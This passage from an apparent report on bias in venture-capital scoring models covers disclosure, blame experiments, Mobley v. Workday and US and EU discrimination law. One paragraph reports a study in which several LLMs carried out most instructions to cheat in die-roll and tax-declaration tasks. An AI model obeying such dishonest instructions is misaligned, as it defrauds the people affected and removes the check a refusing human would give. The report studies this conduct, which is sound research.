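This is a good answer to anyone who thinks models hide bias by their nature. Likewise, the car wash owner could have recorded where every dollar came from. But the second condition for laundering is that the origin is hidden in practice, and Kleinberg and colleagues don't claim that firms currently reveal it. They want rules that require firms to store every component, including the training data, and make it available for testing. Without such safeguards, they warn, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now. In *Algorithms as Discrimination Detectors* (2020), Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues also accept that algorithms, as people apply them today, can increase the risk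 of discrimination.

Even full access would reveal little about motives. Suppose Victor had trained his model to predict whether a company raises another round within a year. The records would show that he chose this label but not why, and he could say that many firms use it because the results arrive quickly. Still, an investigator could ask him about that one choice instead of thousands of refusals.

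The argument also works best for a model that a firm trains once and stores. Kleinberg and colleagues note that systems such as search engines retrain so often that their owners may not keep earlier versions. Similarly, a VC firm that uses another company's LLM to read pitch decks normally has no access to the model's training data, and can't repeat an old assessment after that company withdraws the version that produced it.

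### What firms would have to disclose

To check a VC firm's model for inherited bias, an outsider would need the firm to keep and share at least the following.

| Disclosure | What it would allow an outsider to check |
|---|---|
| The label | Whether the model predicts companies' results or investors' choices |
| The training records, and the rules for including a company | Whether refused companies are missing or count as failures |
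| Every feature offered to the model | Whether it uses likely proxies, or investors' own marks for founders |
| Each version of the model | How a founder's score changes when one fact about her changes |
| All scores, cut-offs and human overrides | Who fell below the cut-off, and whom the partners rescued |
| Founders' gender and ethnicity, for testing only | Whether any of this differs between groups |

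An outsider could tell from the training label alone that a model imitates investors, and a firm could publish that label in one sentence without giving away any founder's data. A list of the model's features is less useful on its own, because a listed feature can be a proxy for one that isn't listed.

Investment firms appear to disclose far less than this. Hernandez and colleagues examined how ten VC firms used data-driven tools. One firm, Follow[the]Seed, analyses more than 200 data points about how keenly customers use a product. Its website described the main categories, such as user growth and retention, but not how the firm assigned the final value or checked the data that founders supplied. Hernandez and colleagues also warn against relying on self-reported results, such as Social Capital's, because firms tend to find success when they want to see it.

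These examples are few and date from 2019 or earlier, and a firm may tell its limited partners more than it puts on its website. But firms have good commercial reasons for secrecy. A model that finds promising companies early is worth less if competitors can copy it, and founders who knew which features it used could adapt to them. Neither reason applies much to a count of how many men and women passed the cut-off. Still, unless the law or a limited partner demands that count, a firm that publishes it mainly invites criticism that its competitors avoid.

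Houston's school district, another case that Rubel and colleagues discuss, shows how closed a scoring system can be even in a public body. From 2012 the district used a private company's software to rate its teachers, and dismissed many of those who scored badly. The teachers could not check their scores. The district also refused to correct individual mistakes, because rerunning the analysis would cost money and might change every other teacher's score. The teachers sued, and a federal court agreed that the system violated their right to due process. The teachers at least knew that they had been scored, whereas a founder whose company is found in public data and rejected by a VC firm's software never learns that the firm considered it.

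## Whether people act and blame differently when a machine decides

A model gives an investor plausible deniability only if people respond to its decisions differently than to a person's decisions. Observers, such as rejected founders and limited partners, may blame the firm less. Decision-makers may also let a machine produce a result they would be ashamed to choose themselves, or follow a biased score they could have overruled. Researchers have tested both observers and decision-makers, mostly using students and paid online participants. None of the experiments below tested investors.

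### Not knowing and not choosing

People can have plausible deniability without a machine. Economists study this with the dictator game, in which one participant decides how much money they and another person receive. Many people give up some money to be fair. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) changed the game so that participants could avoid learning how their choice would affect the other person. Participants could find out for free with one click, but some chose not to, and fair choices became less common.

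Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed the result with a double-blind design, which normally means not even the experimenters know who chose what. This makes it less likely that participants were only trying to impress the researchers. They may have wanted to avoid seeing themselves as unfair.

These decision-makers resemble Diane, the invented investor who never counts the women on her shortlists. A partner who relies on gut feeling can also avoid counting, but a model gives Diane a reason to think she doesn't need to. Her colleagues may make it easier for her to avoid counting. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*, which applies such experiments to racial discrimination, argues that people can maintain a biased belief much more easily when all their peers share it.

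People can also avoid blame by letting someone else decide. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) put students in Zurich into groups of four. Player A could give everyone five points, or give nine each to himself and player B and one each to the other two. He could instead let B make this choice. Afterwards, one of the other two could spend a point to take up to seven points from the rest of the group. The researchers used this punishment to measure blame.

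When A chose the unfair split himself, he lost an average of 4.27 points to punishment. When he let B choose and B was unfair, A lost 1.31 points and B lost 3.96. Delegating removed about 69% of A's punishment, although he gained just as much from the unfair split. Delegating was also the most profitable choice, with an expected payoff of 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for choosing the unfair one. When nobody could punish them, 17% of A players delegated, compared with 56% when somebody could.

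In another version, A could leave the choice to a computerised die that picked the unfair split 40% of the time. This protected him less, reducing his loss by about 36%, from 4.64 points when he chose the unfair split himself to 2.98 when the die chose it. Like the die, a scoring model can't be punished, but observers can blame the people who built it. A VC firm that buys its scores from a vendor may therefore avoid more blame than one that trains its own model, although the experiment didn't test this.

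Delegating a decision can reduce blame even when the person who takes it over has no real power. *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary* (Oexl, 2013) found that participants received less punishment when they passed the choice to someone who had only unfair options. A firm might likewise avoid some blame by letting an analyst choose between two models that both favour men.

Decision-makers who delegate only the announcement of an unfair decision can be punished more for it. In an experiment by Garofalo and Rott, reported in *Shifting blame*, decision-makers made the choice themselves but sometimes had a spokesperson announce it. When blame could be shifted, recipients punished both the decision-maker and the spokesperson more often and more heavily for unfair decisions that the spokesperson announced. The researchers attribute this to how the spokespersons delivered the news.

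### Outrage at an algorithm

Bigman, Wilson and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, compared how people judge the same discrimination when it comes from a person and when it comes from an algorithm. In several of their eight studies, participants read about AeonTech, a fictional software company that hired almost no women. The company first rated each applicant from one to five stars, and a hiring committee saw only those with the most stars. The ratings systematically marked women down. Some participants read that an algorithm rated the applicants, and others that a human resources specialist did. VC firms that apply a cut-off before their partners meet a founder screen in much the same way.

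The table shows average ratings from 0 to 100.

| What participants rated | Participants | Algorithm | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| How objective the screener was | 230 | 51.0 | 25.5 |
| Outrage at the discrimination | 770 | 61.1 | 73.4 |
| Outrage at the company, before learning of any discrimination | 458 | 23.6 | 11.4 |
| Outrage at the company, afterwards | 458 | 64.5 | 60.2 |
| The company's liability for intentional discrimination | 225 | 49.1 | 66.6 |

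The first row is the most direct evidence that people take an algorithm's output as neutral. Participants rated the algorithm twice as objective as the person, even though they had just read that the algorithm marked women down. But its rating of 51 is in the middle of the scale, so they hardly thought it was impartial.

The difference in outrage in the second row is 0.42 standard deviations. This means a random participant who read about the human specialist would be more outraged than a random participant who read about the algorithm about 62% of the time. Participants also thought the algorithm was less motivated by prejudice than the specialist, and this perception statistically accounted for the whole difference in outrage.

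The difference in outrage was not statistically significant in the initial sample of 240 people, so Bigman and colleagues recruited more. Adding participants after seeing a result increases the risk of a false finding, but the difference in the larger sample also met a stricter statistical threshold. Five further experiments on gender, race and age discrimination found the same pattern. The effect ranged from 0.80 standard deviations in the smallest sample (122 people) to 0.26 in the largest (about 1,500 people in the UK), and the true effect is probably closer to 0.26.

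Bigman and colleagues don't call this reaction irrational, since an algorithm doesn't dislike anyone. But if the model inherited its bias from investors, it is a mistake to conclude that no prejudice was involved.

Another of their studies, with 783 participants, suggests that a discriminating algorithm provokes more outrage when people know it came from a prejudiced source. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated their outrage at 5.85 when a person discriminated and 5.52 when an algorithm did. The rating for the algorithm rose to 5.83 if they read that it came from a company known for treating women badly, and fell to 4.96 if it came from a company founded by women that paid men and women equally. A VC firm that admitted its model had learned from biased partners might therefore face as much outrage as the partners would. However, the study varied who wrote the algorithm, not what data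 it learned from.

Knowing more about AI doesn't seem to make people more suspicious of it. Among 155 Norwegian technology workers, those who rated their own knowledge of AI highest showed the largest difference in outrage between human and machine decisions, and those who rated it low showed no difference.

### Blame for the company

A rejected founder can complain about the firm but not usefully about its software, so outrage at the company matters more for deniability. Using an algorithm gave much weaker protection against this outrage. Participants disliked AeonTech's use of an algorithm before they knew of any discrimination. Learning of the discrimination raised their outrage by 40.9 points if an algorithm was responsible and by 48.7 if a person was. Outrage still ended up slightly higher at the company that used the algorithm, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

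Bigman and colleagues found that participants who compared two discriminating companies side by side judged the one that used an algorithm somewhat less harshly. It scored 54.4 on a combined measure of blame, anger and support for punishment, while the other company scored 59.7. When both companies hired unusually many women, the one that used an algorithm also got less credit, at 41.9 compared with 50.8. A VC firm that adopts a fair model may therefore get less praise than one whose partners choose fairly.

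The liability result is the largest difference in the company's favour, but it is narrow because participants read that the female applicants' lawsuit required proof of intentional prejudice. They may have doubted that an algorithm could have such an intention and still thought the company should compensate the women. All the participants were men, because the researchers wanted the views of people whom the discrimination didn't affect. In the large UK sample, men were clearly less outraged by an algorithm, but the evidence for women was borderline, so female founders may be less forgiving than the averages suggest.

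Other research contradicts the explanation. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reports four studies, with 1,252 participants in total, in which people thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a person who did the same thing. Bigman worked on both projects, so rivalry between research groups doesn't explain the disagreement. The cause of the reversal is unclear, and a firm can't rely on the public to see its model as free of prejudice.

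People can also be less concerned about discrimination by AI but no less willing to act against discrimination. In *When AI is sexist*, Akay, Kanero and Bagci (2026) gave people in Türkiye and the United States fictional news reports about discrimination against women. Participants in both countries saw discrimination by AI as less of a threat to women than discrimination by people, but they were no less willing to donate, protest or sign a petition for women's equal treatment. The researchers asked only what participants intended to do and didn't check whether they did it.

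The evidence suggests that observers overall are modestly less outraged by discrimination when an algorithm makes the decision than when a person does. Using an algorithm still gives the company little reliable protection from blame, and may give it even less if people already object to its use of one.

### Choosing the training data

The evidence about decision-makers is stronger. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) used a task in which participants could lie for money. Participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent per point they reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest report paid 35 cents and reporting ten sixes paid 60.

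The researchers randomly divided 597 people into four groups. One group reported the rolls themselves, and the other three had a machine report them. In a second experiment with 801 people, those in the machine groups could choose whether to use the machine, and about half did. The results were almost the same.

| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported them personally | 95% |
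| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Chose the machine's training data | about 50% |
| Set a goal between accuracy and profit | about 15% |

Participants who wrote rules had to state any lie, for example by telling the machine to report a six whenever the die showed a two. Those who chose training data only had to pick one of three sets of examples. In the first set, every report matched the roll, in the second, some were higher, and in the third, every report was a six. Each set showed ten rolls but only five reports, to mimic how programmers rarely inspect all their data.

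The machine's behaviour was based on records of 96 people who had done the same task themselves for money before the experiment. The program measured how far reports in the chosen data departed from the real rolls, then adjusted new rolls in a similar way, with some randomness. Participants could therefore make money by having the machine copy other people's dishonesty without telling it to lie, and about half did.

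The participants probably understood what they were choosing. When a separate group saw the three sets, their most common prediction of how the machine would behave was correct for each set. Köbis and colleagues argue that people avoid cheating partly because they don't want to see themselves as dishonest, and that this concern matters less when they don't have to spell out the dishonest act.

The design may exaggerate the effect. Two of the three training sets and six of the seven goal settings counted as cheating, so someone who chose at random would appear honest only 33% of the time when choosing data and 14% of the time when setting goals. The share of people who appeared honest when setting goals was close to 14%. The researchers found the same pattern when they analysed the reported rolls instead of the share of honest people, but careless choices would raise the reported rolls too.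 Participants who weren't paying attention could account for some of the difference between writing rules and choosing data, though it is hard to explain all of it this way.

A VC firm makes a similar choice when it decides which past deals to use and which label to predict. A partner who preferred to fund men could propose training on the firm's own funding decisions without anyone having to mention gender. The experiment suggests that many ordinary people would do this if they profited from it. However, participants could see that the data was dishonest, while a firm may not know that its deal records are biased. Participants also profited from cheating, whereas a firm loses money if its model rejects good companies. The result applies best to investors like Victor, who want the biased outcome, or to those who suspect a bias and find it convenient.

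In a further experiment, participants chose between agents after seeing how each had reported past rolls. They preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest agent if it was a machine than if it was a person. This resembles a firm trying several vendors' models and buying the one that best matches its past deals.

How people gave instructions seems to have mattered more than whether a machine received them. When 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, at about the same rate for people as for machines. In a similar task about declaring taxable income, participants asked machines to cheat slightly more than people. On average, they wanted a machine to declare 82.9% of their income and a person to declare 85.0%.

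People and LLMs differed much more in whether they obeyed. Across the two tasks, people carried out roughly 25 to 40% of instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money, while LLMs carried out roughly 60 to 95%. The LLMs were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all much older than the ones firms use now, and newer ones may refuse more often. But a simple scoring model trained on deals can't refuse. An analyst whose boss told her to keep women off the shortlist could object or tell someone, and a firm that replaces her with such a model loses that check.

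### Whether a human reviewer corrects the model

Nearly all the VC firms that Hellmann and colleagues studied leave the final decision to people. This would limit the harm if those people noticed a model's bias and corrected it. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people do so in hiring, with 528 online participants who chose applicants to interview.

For each job, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three. Two of the applicants were White men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, as their names and club memberships indicated. Earlier raters had judged these four about equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any trial in which a participant picked him. In every remaining trial, the participant therefore picked either two White applicants and one from the other group, or the reverse.

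Participants first chose without help and then with recommendations from a simulated AI. The researchers based the moderate level of bias on how three real language models ranked similar résumés. The table shows the results for well-paid jobs, using a statistical model's estimates of participants' choices.

| What the AI did | How often the AI favoured White applicants | How often participants did |
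|---|---|---|
| Made no recommendation | n/a | 49% |
| Treated both groups equally | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately favoured White applicants | 74% | 75% |
| Moderately favoured the other group | 26% | 25% |
| Recommended only White applicants | 100% | 90% |
| Recommended only the other group | 0% | 9% |

Participants corrected none of the moderate bias and only about a tenth of the extreme bias. Without the AI they treated the groups equally, so the bias here came entirely from the recommendations. Previous hiring experience made no significant difference. Even participants who thought the recommendations were poor followed them in some conditions. When the AI recommended only non-White applicants, these sceptics were 44.6% less likely to favour White applicants than without AI.

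Participants' willingness to follow the AI is less alarming because the applicants were equally good. Somebody had to miss out, and participants could follow the recommendation without choosing a worse applicant. The experiment doesn't show that they would have accepted a clearly worse applicant because an AI preferred him. But if a tie-breaker always favours the same group, equally good people in the other group lose out. Ties may also be common among pre-seed companies, because investors know little about them.

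Each participant also saw only a few sets of recommendations, which gave them little chance to notice a pattern. A partner who used the same model for a year and tracked its recommendations would have a better chance. Wilson and colleagues note that earlier studies disagree about whether people amplify or reduce an AI's bias. Their experiment included only male applicants, so it doesn't show how people respond to gender bias.

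As a possible remedy, the researchers also had some participants take a test of their unconscious associations between race and social status before seeing the résumés. This appeared to raise the selection of applicants who didn't fit the job's stereotype by about 13%, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

Participants followed the AI just as closely when it favoured Black, Asian or Hispanic applicants. If investors behave the same way, a fair model could lead biased partners to make fairer choices, and a biased one could mislead partners who would otherwise have chosen fairly. The experiment probably understates how much those partners would be misled, because its participants could read the résumés of applicants the AI passed over, whereas partners may see only a shortlist.

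## Who is legally responsible for a biased investment model

Few US discrimination laws apply to buying shares in a company, so most claims against Diane, the invented investor who never counts the women on her shortlists, would fail before a judge looked at her model. If a claim did go ahead, she could truthfully say that she didn't know the model was biased. Whether this would protect her depends partly on whether the founder has to prove intent.

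### Treatment and impact

US law recognises two main kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, and whoever sues must prove intent. Disparate impact means using a neutral rule that harms one group more without adequate justification, whether or not the harm is intended.

The Supreme Court established the disparate impact rule in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power required a high school diploma and passing test scores for its better jobs. These requirements excluded far more Black applicants than White ones, and the company couldn't show that they measured ability to do the work. Congress wrote the rule into employment law in 1991. An applicant must first show that a specific practice causes a significant gap between groups. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the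 business. Even if the employer shows this, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an alternative that would serve it as well with a smaller gap.

Suppose this rule covered investors, and Diane's model shortlisted women half as often as men. That is below the four-fifths ratio that federal guidelines from 1978 used as a warning sign. Ignorance would not be a defence, but Diane would probably answer that the model's scores predict success. A founder could then point to Lyonnet and Stern's revenue model, which selected more women than French venture capitalists did and also selected better companies.

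Disparate treatment is much harder to prove. Victor, who built his model to exclude women, would be liable if a founder could prove why he chose its features. Diane probably wouldn't be liable, because knowing that a rule harms a group isn't the same as intending the harm. Removing gender from the model also helps a firm's defence, even when other features carry the same information.

A founder might argue that the discriminatory intent came from the partners whose decisions trained the model. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), the Supreme Court held that an employer can be liable when a prejudiced supervisor causes an unprejudiced manager to dismiss someone. But the supervisor must have intended the dismissal or a similar action. A partner who turned down women in 2015 did not intend to affect a founder whom a model would score in 2026, so this argument would be hard to win.

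### Loans, jobs and contracts

The main federal discrimination laws cover particular kinds of transaction.

| Law | What it covers | Gender | Ethnicity | Must the founder prove intent? | Does it cover buying shares? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title VII of the Civil Rights Act | Jobs | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Loans and other credit, including to businesses | Yes | Yes | Disputed | No |
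| Section 1981 | Making and enforcing contracts | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An investor who buys shares doesn't employ the founder or lend her money. Convertible notes, which some startups use in their first rounds, may be an exception under the credit law because they are loans that later turn into shares.

Section 1981 comes from the Civil Rights Act of 1866 and gives everyone the same right to make contracts "as is enjoyed by white citizens". Courts read this to cover ancestry and ethnicity as well as race. An investment agreement is a contract, so the law applies to investors, but a founder who sues has to meet a strict test. In *Comcast v. National Association of African American-Owned Media* (2020), a Black-owned television company argued that Comcast had refused to carry its channels partly because of race. The Supreme Court held that race must be a but-for cause and not just a factor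 in the refusal, so the company had to show that it would have got the contract if its owner's race had been different.

Statistics rarely prove that bias changed the result for one person. Suppose the 200 women in the earlier example of 1,000 startups were instead founders from an ethnic minority. Investors funded ten of them but would have funded 20 without the bias. The bias therefore changed the result for ten of the 190 they refused, or one in 19. Even with strong evidence that the investors were biased, any one refused founder was probably not among those ten.

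A model seems to make the but-for test easier to apply, because anyone with access can change one fact about a founder and recalculate the score. In the first worked example, removing a founder's elite degree put her below the cut-off. This proves that the degree was a but-for cause, but not that her ethnicity was. Ethnicity can't be tested this way if the model has no ethnicity feature.

In *Comcast*, the Supreme Court also left open whether Section 1981 protects the steps before a contract. Justice Ginsburg argued in a separate opinion that it should, since an applicant can suffer discrimination even if she would have been denied the contract anyway. If courts agreed, a founder might have a claim because a biased model denied her fair consideration, without having to prove that she would otherwise have received an investment.

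The law is easier to use against a funder who states a racial preference openly. Fearless Fund, an Atlanta VC firm run by Black women, held a contest that gave $20,000 grants to businesses owned mostly by Black women. The American Alliance for Equal Rights, a group that opposes racial preferences, sued. In June 2024, a federal appeals court ruled 2–1 that the contest probably violated Section 1981 and ordered the firm to suspend it. The two sides settled that September, and the contest ended.

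The Fearless Fund case concerned grants, but the court treated the contest rules as a contract, and an investment agreement is more clearly a contract. Fearless Fund had published its criterion, so the plaintiff did not have to prove a hidden motive. A firm whose model inherits an unstated bias against Black founders therefore faces less legal risk under Section 1981 than a firm that openly tries to make up for that bias.

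State law can go further. California bars businesses from refusing to contract with anyone in the state because of sex, race or several other traits. The ban could cover an investor who turns down women, but a founder would generally still have to prove that the discrimination was intentional.

### Mobley v. Workday

A lawsuit over hiring software is the main US test of whether the supplier of a screening tool can be liable for discrimination. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through software made by Workday, and every employer rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., 55 minutes after he applied. In February 2023 he sued Workday but did not sue any of the employers.

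Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint but let him revise it. In July 2024, her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024) allowed the revised complaint's disparate impact claims on race, age and disability to proceed. At this stage a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true, so she did not decide whether the software discriminated.

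Lin's main reason was that Title VII defines an employer to include "any agent" of one. Mobley alleged that Workday's customers had handed over part of their hiring by letting its software reject some applicants and recommend others. If so, Workday was their agent and could be liable itself. Lin saw no legal difference between handing this work to software and to a person. But a supplier of spreadsheets would not be liable if an employer used one to sort applicants by birthdate and remove everyone over forty, because the spreadsheet takes no part in choosing whom to hire.

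Lin also described a case like that of Owen, the invented investor who trusts his vendor's false report. In her example, a vendor knowingly sells software that rejects graduates of historically Black colleges, and the employers don't know. Workday's lawyer accepted that the employers could not be liable for intentional discrimination without knowing what was happening. Lin wrote that if the vendor couldn't be liable either, nobody would be. She held that a vendor in this position can be liable as the employers' "agent".

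The judge accepted that the software could plausibly infer Mobley's race and age from his degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college, and his graduation year. But she dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination, including the one under Section 1981. He had argued that Workday knew its tools had discriminatory effects, but she held that being "merely aware" of them was not enough. By the same reasoning, proof that Diane knew of such effects would not be enough to make her liable for disparate treatment.

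In May 2025, Lin provisionally let people aged forty and over join the age claim as a group. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, she thought the same evidence could show whether the software had a disparate impact, even if employers gave its recommendations different weight. Chang reports in *Algorithm as Agent* that the software processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. In July 2025, Lin extended the claim to cover two features from HiredScore, a company Workday had bought the year before.

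Workday tried to end the age claim in early 2026, arguing that federal age law doesn't let job applicants sue over disparate impact. The company said an earlier ruling that applicants can sue was no longer valid because the Supreme Court had since stopped judges from deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. HR Dive reports that Judge Lin rejected this argument. MLex's *Workday partly loses bid to dismiss US discrimination claims* (2026) reports that the same order, issued in March, dismissed claims under California law and a disability claim but let the plaintiffs revise them.

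The plaintiffs have had more trouble getting evidence. In May 2026, another judge refused to make Workday hand over the results of its own bias tests. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that attorney-client privilege protected the results because Workday's lawyers had selected the test data and used the results to give legal advice. Workday did not lose that protection by mentioning its bias testing in a public fact sheet.

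The judge also held that Workday did not control its customers' data on applicants. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) traces this to Workday's contracts, under which each customer owns its data. When the plaintiffs asked some customers instead, those customers told them to get the data from Workday. A supplier of founder scores could write similar contracts and have its lawyers run its tests. However, the judge ordered Workday to hand over demographic records on its own workforce, because it hires with the same tools.

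On 22 June 2026, Lin allowed the revised California claims to proceed. Workday had argued that its liability should depend on its customers' liability, but she held that under California law it is directly liable for its own part in hiring. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that she also let one plaintiff argue that the software treats signs of medical leave as a proxy for disability. She dismissed a new claim of bias against Asian Americans because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it.

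Soon afterwards, in the latest significant ruling, Lin refused to let Workday appeal immediately on whether job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under age discrimination law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. On 10 November, Workday asked her to break up the group bringing age claims, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and not to allow wider groups for race, sex, age and disability claims. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes Workday's claim to be a vendor that "made none of the decisions". Workday also says two companies built the three disputed features and each customer chooses and configures them. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

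### When a recommendation counts as a decision

Chang argues that Workday should be held liable as an "agent" in the ordinary legal sense, meaning one who works on someone else's behalf and under their control. One objection is that employers can't control software whose workings they can't inspect. Chang replies that they can still change its settings, overrule its results or cancel the contract, and that a right to control counts even if nobody uses it. Workday's statement that customers configure the features may help it argue that their cases are too different to group together, but it also supports Chang's point about control.

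When software only recommends people, Chang would treat its vendor as an agent if recruiters almost never overrule the software, but not if they treat it as one source of information among several. The reviewers in Wilson and colleagues' experiment followed moderately biased recommendations almost exactly, so under this test the vendor would be an agent. Chang also cites *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), in which the Supreme Court held that an employer can't excuse a discriminatory test by later promoting enough people from the affected group. If the same law covered investors, a VC firm couldn't defend a biased cut-off by pointing out that its partners had funded a fair share of the women who got past it.

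The test would treat a database that lists startups like the spreadsheet, and a product that scores their founders, such as CB Insights' Management Mosaic, more like Workday's software. But an employer's agent is liable because discrimination by employers is illegal. Investors have no equivalent federal duty to avoid gender bias when buying shares, so a vendor has no such duty to share.

In January 2026, some job applicants sued Eightfold, which recommends candidates to recruiters, under a different law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act. It gives people rights over reports that companies compile about them, including the rights to see the reports and dispute errors, without requiring them to prove discrimination. A similar claim would at least let founders find out that they had a score. The law may not cover founder scores, though, because it is mainly about personal credit, insurance and jobs.

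### The retreat from disparate impact

On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it US policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts" and directed agencies to give such cases low priority. An executive order can't repeal a law, so employees and job applicants can still sue under Title VII.

The order has nevertheless changed what the government does. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law, adopted a policy in September 2025 of closing disparate impact complaints. *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), by the law firm Seyfarth, describes a lawsuit against this policy by a former Amazon delivery driver. She had complained that strict quotas left no time for toilet breaks, which she said affected women more. The firm thinks her case is unlikely to change the agency's priorities. In December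 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money.

Credit regulation has moved in the same direction. In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed a rule stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover disparate impact. Some states are trying to fill the gap. *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement* (Place, 2026) reports that California's legislature has passed a bill to let the state step up enforcement in lending and housing. Neither measure directly affects a VC firm that buys shares, but the federal proposal makes federal agencies less likely to extend disparate impact to investment.

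Critics of disparate impact liability make two main arguments. First, groups can have different results even when everyone is treated the same, so a gap shouldn't create a presumption of wrongdoing. Second, a company that fears a lawsuit may start choosing people by race or sex to equalize its numbers, which is itself disparate treatment. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven threw out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because White candidates had done much better than Black ones. The Supreme Court held that the city could not do this out of fear of a disparate impact lawsuit unless it had strong evidence that it would lose.

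The first objection is somewhat persuasive for investment models, since even one trained on a clean measure of success may select fewer women. Disparate impact law lets the employer justify such a practice, but proving the justification can be expensive. A small VC firm might find it cheaper to stop using a model and go back to gut feeling, which is much harder to challenge.

The second objection is weaker here than it was in New Haven. A firm can often reduce a gap without treating any founder differently because of gender or ethnicity, for example by training its model to predict revenue instead of past funding. Requiring firms to consider such changes before buying or building a model would create less pressure for quotas than judging them only on their final numbers.

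A court would have to look closely at what the model was trained to predict. If the court accepted accuracy at predicting "was funded" as a business justification, it would let the firm use past investors' bias as a defence.

### California's missing reports

California has passed a law specifically about VC firms and the founders they fund. According to Lee's *California Law Requiring Venture Capital Firms to Disclose Diversity Data*, it covers firms that have headquarters or significant operations in the state, invest in Californian businesses, or take money from Californian residents. Each firm must ask founders about their gender identity, race, ethnicity, disability and other traits, though founders don't have to answer. The firm reports the combined, anonymous results to the state every year.

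The first reports were due on 1 April 2026, but in March California's financial regulator suspended the law until it has written detailed regulations, according to Cooley (2026). The regulator said it was responding to comments from "various stakeholders", according to Lowenstein Sandler. It planned to consult for some months before starting the formal process. Once that process starts, the regulator has a year to finish it, according to Morrison Foerster's *California’s Mandatory Diversity Reporting for VC Fund Managers Starts March 1, 2026*.

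Even complete reports would reveal little about a firm's model, because they cover only founders whose companies received money and omit those who fell below the cut-off. If women led 9% of a firm's investments, the reports wouldn't show whether women led 9% or 30% of the companies it scored. Voluntary answers can also mislead, as they did in Crunchbase's diversity listing. The reports would still let people compare firms and follow one firm over time. A sudden fall in women's share of investments after a firm adopted a model would be a reason to ask for its screening figures.

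### Colorado and the European Union

Colorado passed the first broad US state law on AI discrimination in 2024, and later postponed its original start date of February 2026. As passed, it requires companies that make or use AI for important decisions about consumers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, including disparate impact. These include decisions about jobs, housing, insurance and "a financial or lending service". The law may not cover investment decisions, because it protects individual residents of Colorado, and an investor who buys shares in a company isn't obviously providing a service to its founder. A founder might still argue that investment is a financial service.

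The EU's AI Act (2024) is clearer. Its strictest rules for ordinary commercial uses apply to a list of high-risk systems, and investing in companies isn't on the list. The list does include recruitment software and systems that assess the creditworthiness of "natural persons", meaning people and not companies. CB Insights' so-called credit score for founders doesn't predict whether they will repay a debt. Most of the rules for listed systems were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. The delay wouldn't affect a VC firm whose software isn't listed.

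A 2010 European directive on self-employed people may reach further, because it bans direct and indirect sex discrimination in setting up or expanding a business. Indirect discrimination is close to disparate impact, so a founder would not need to prove intent. It is less clear whether the directive covers a private investor's refusal to buy shares.

### A proposal for venture capital

*Mitigating Artificial Intelligence Bias in Venture Capital* (Díaz Thomas, 2022), an article in a University of Miami law review, argues that Congress works too slowly to keep up with AI. To close the gap in US law, it recommends starting with soft law, meaning professional guidelines and industry codes that aren't binding by themselves. Courts would enforce these codes case by case using existing principles of fairness, and public pressure would push firms to test their models.

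In the longer term, Díaz Thomas wants Congress to do four things:

- name an agency with clear authority over AI bias in venture capital, such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC);
- extend the ban on discrimination from jobs to VC funding;
- let the agency audit both the training data and the algorithm, much as the tax authority audits accounts; and
- give founders a right to sue.

The article's short-term plan, self-regulation, is weak because courts usually can't enforce a voluntary code against a firm that never agreed to it. Its example is an alliance of large companies such as Walmart and General Motors, which have customers and reputations to protect. Most VC firms are far less exposed to public pressure.

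The long-term plan addresses the real gaps. Access to the training data would show whether a model predicts success or past funding, and a right to sue would matter when an agency chose not to act. But it is unclear from the proposal whether founders would have to prove intent. Diane would probably escape liability if they did, and every objection to disparate impact would apply if they didn't. It would also be odd to ban bias only when an investor uses AI, since a firm could avoid the law by going back to intuition.

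Díaz Thomas takes the European approach as a model and expected the EU AI Act to treat biased VC software as high-risk. That expectation was based on the 2021 draft, and the final list of high-risk uses doesn't support it. Díaz Thomas also suggests, incorrectly, that the Act protects EU citizens wherever they live. The Act applies to companies outside the EU if they sell the system in the EU or people use its output there.

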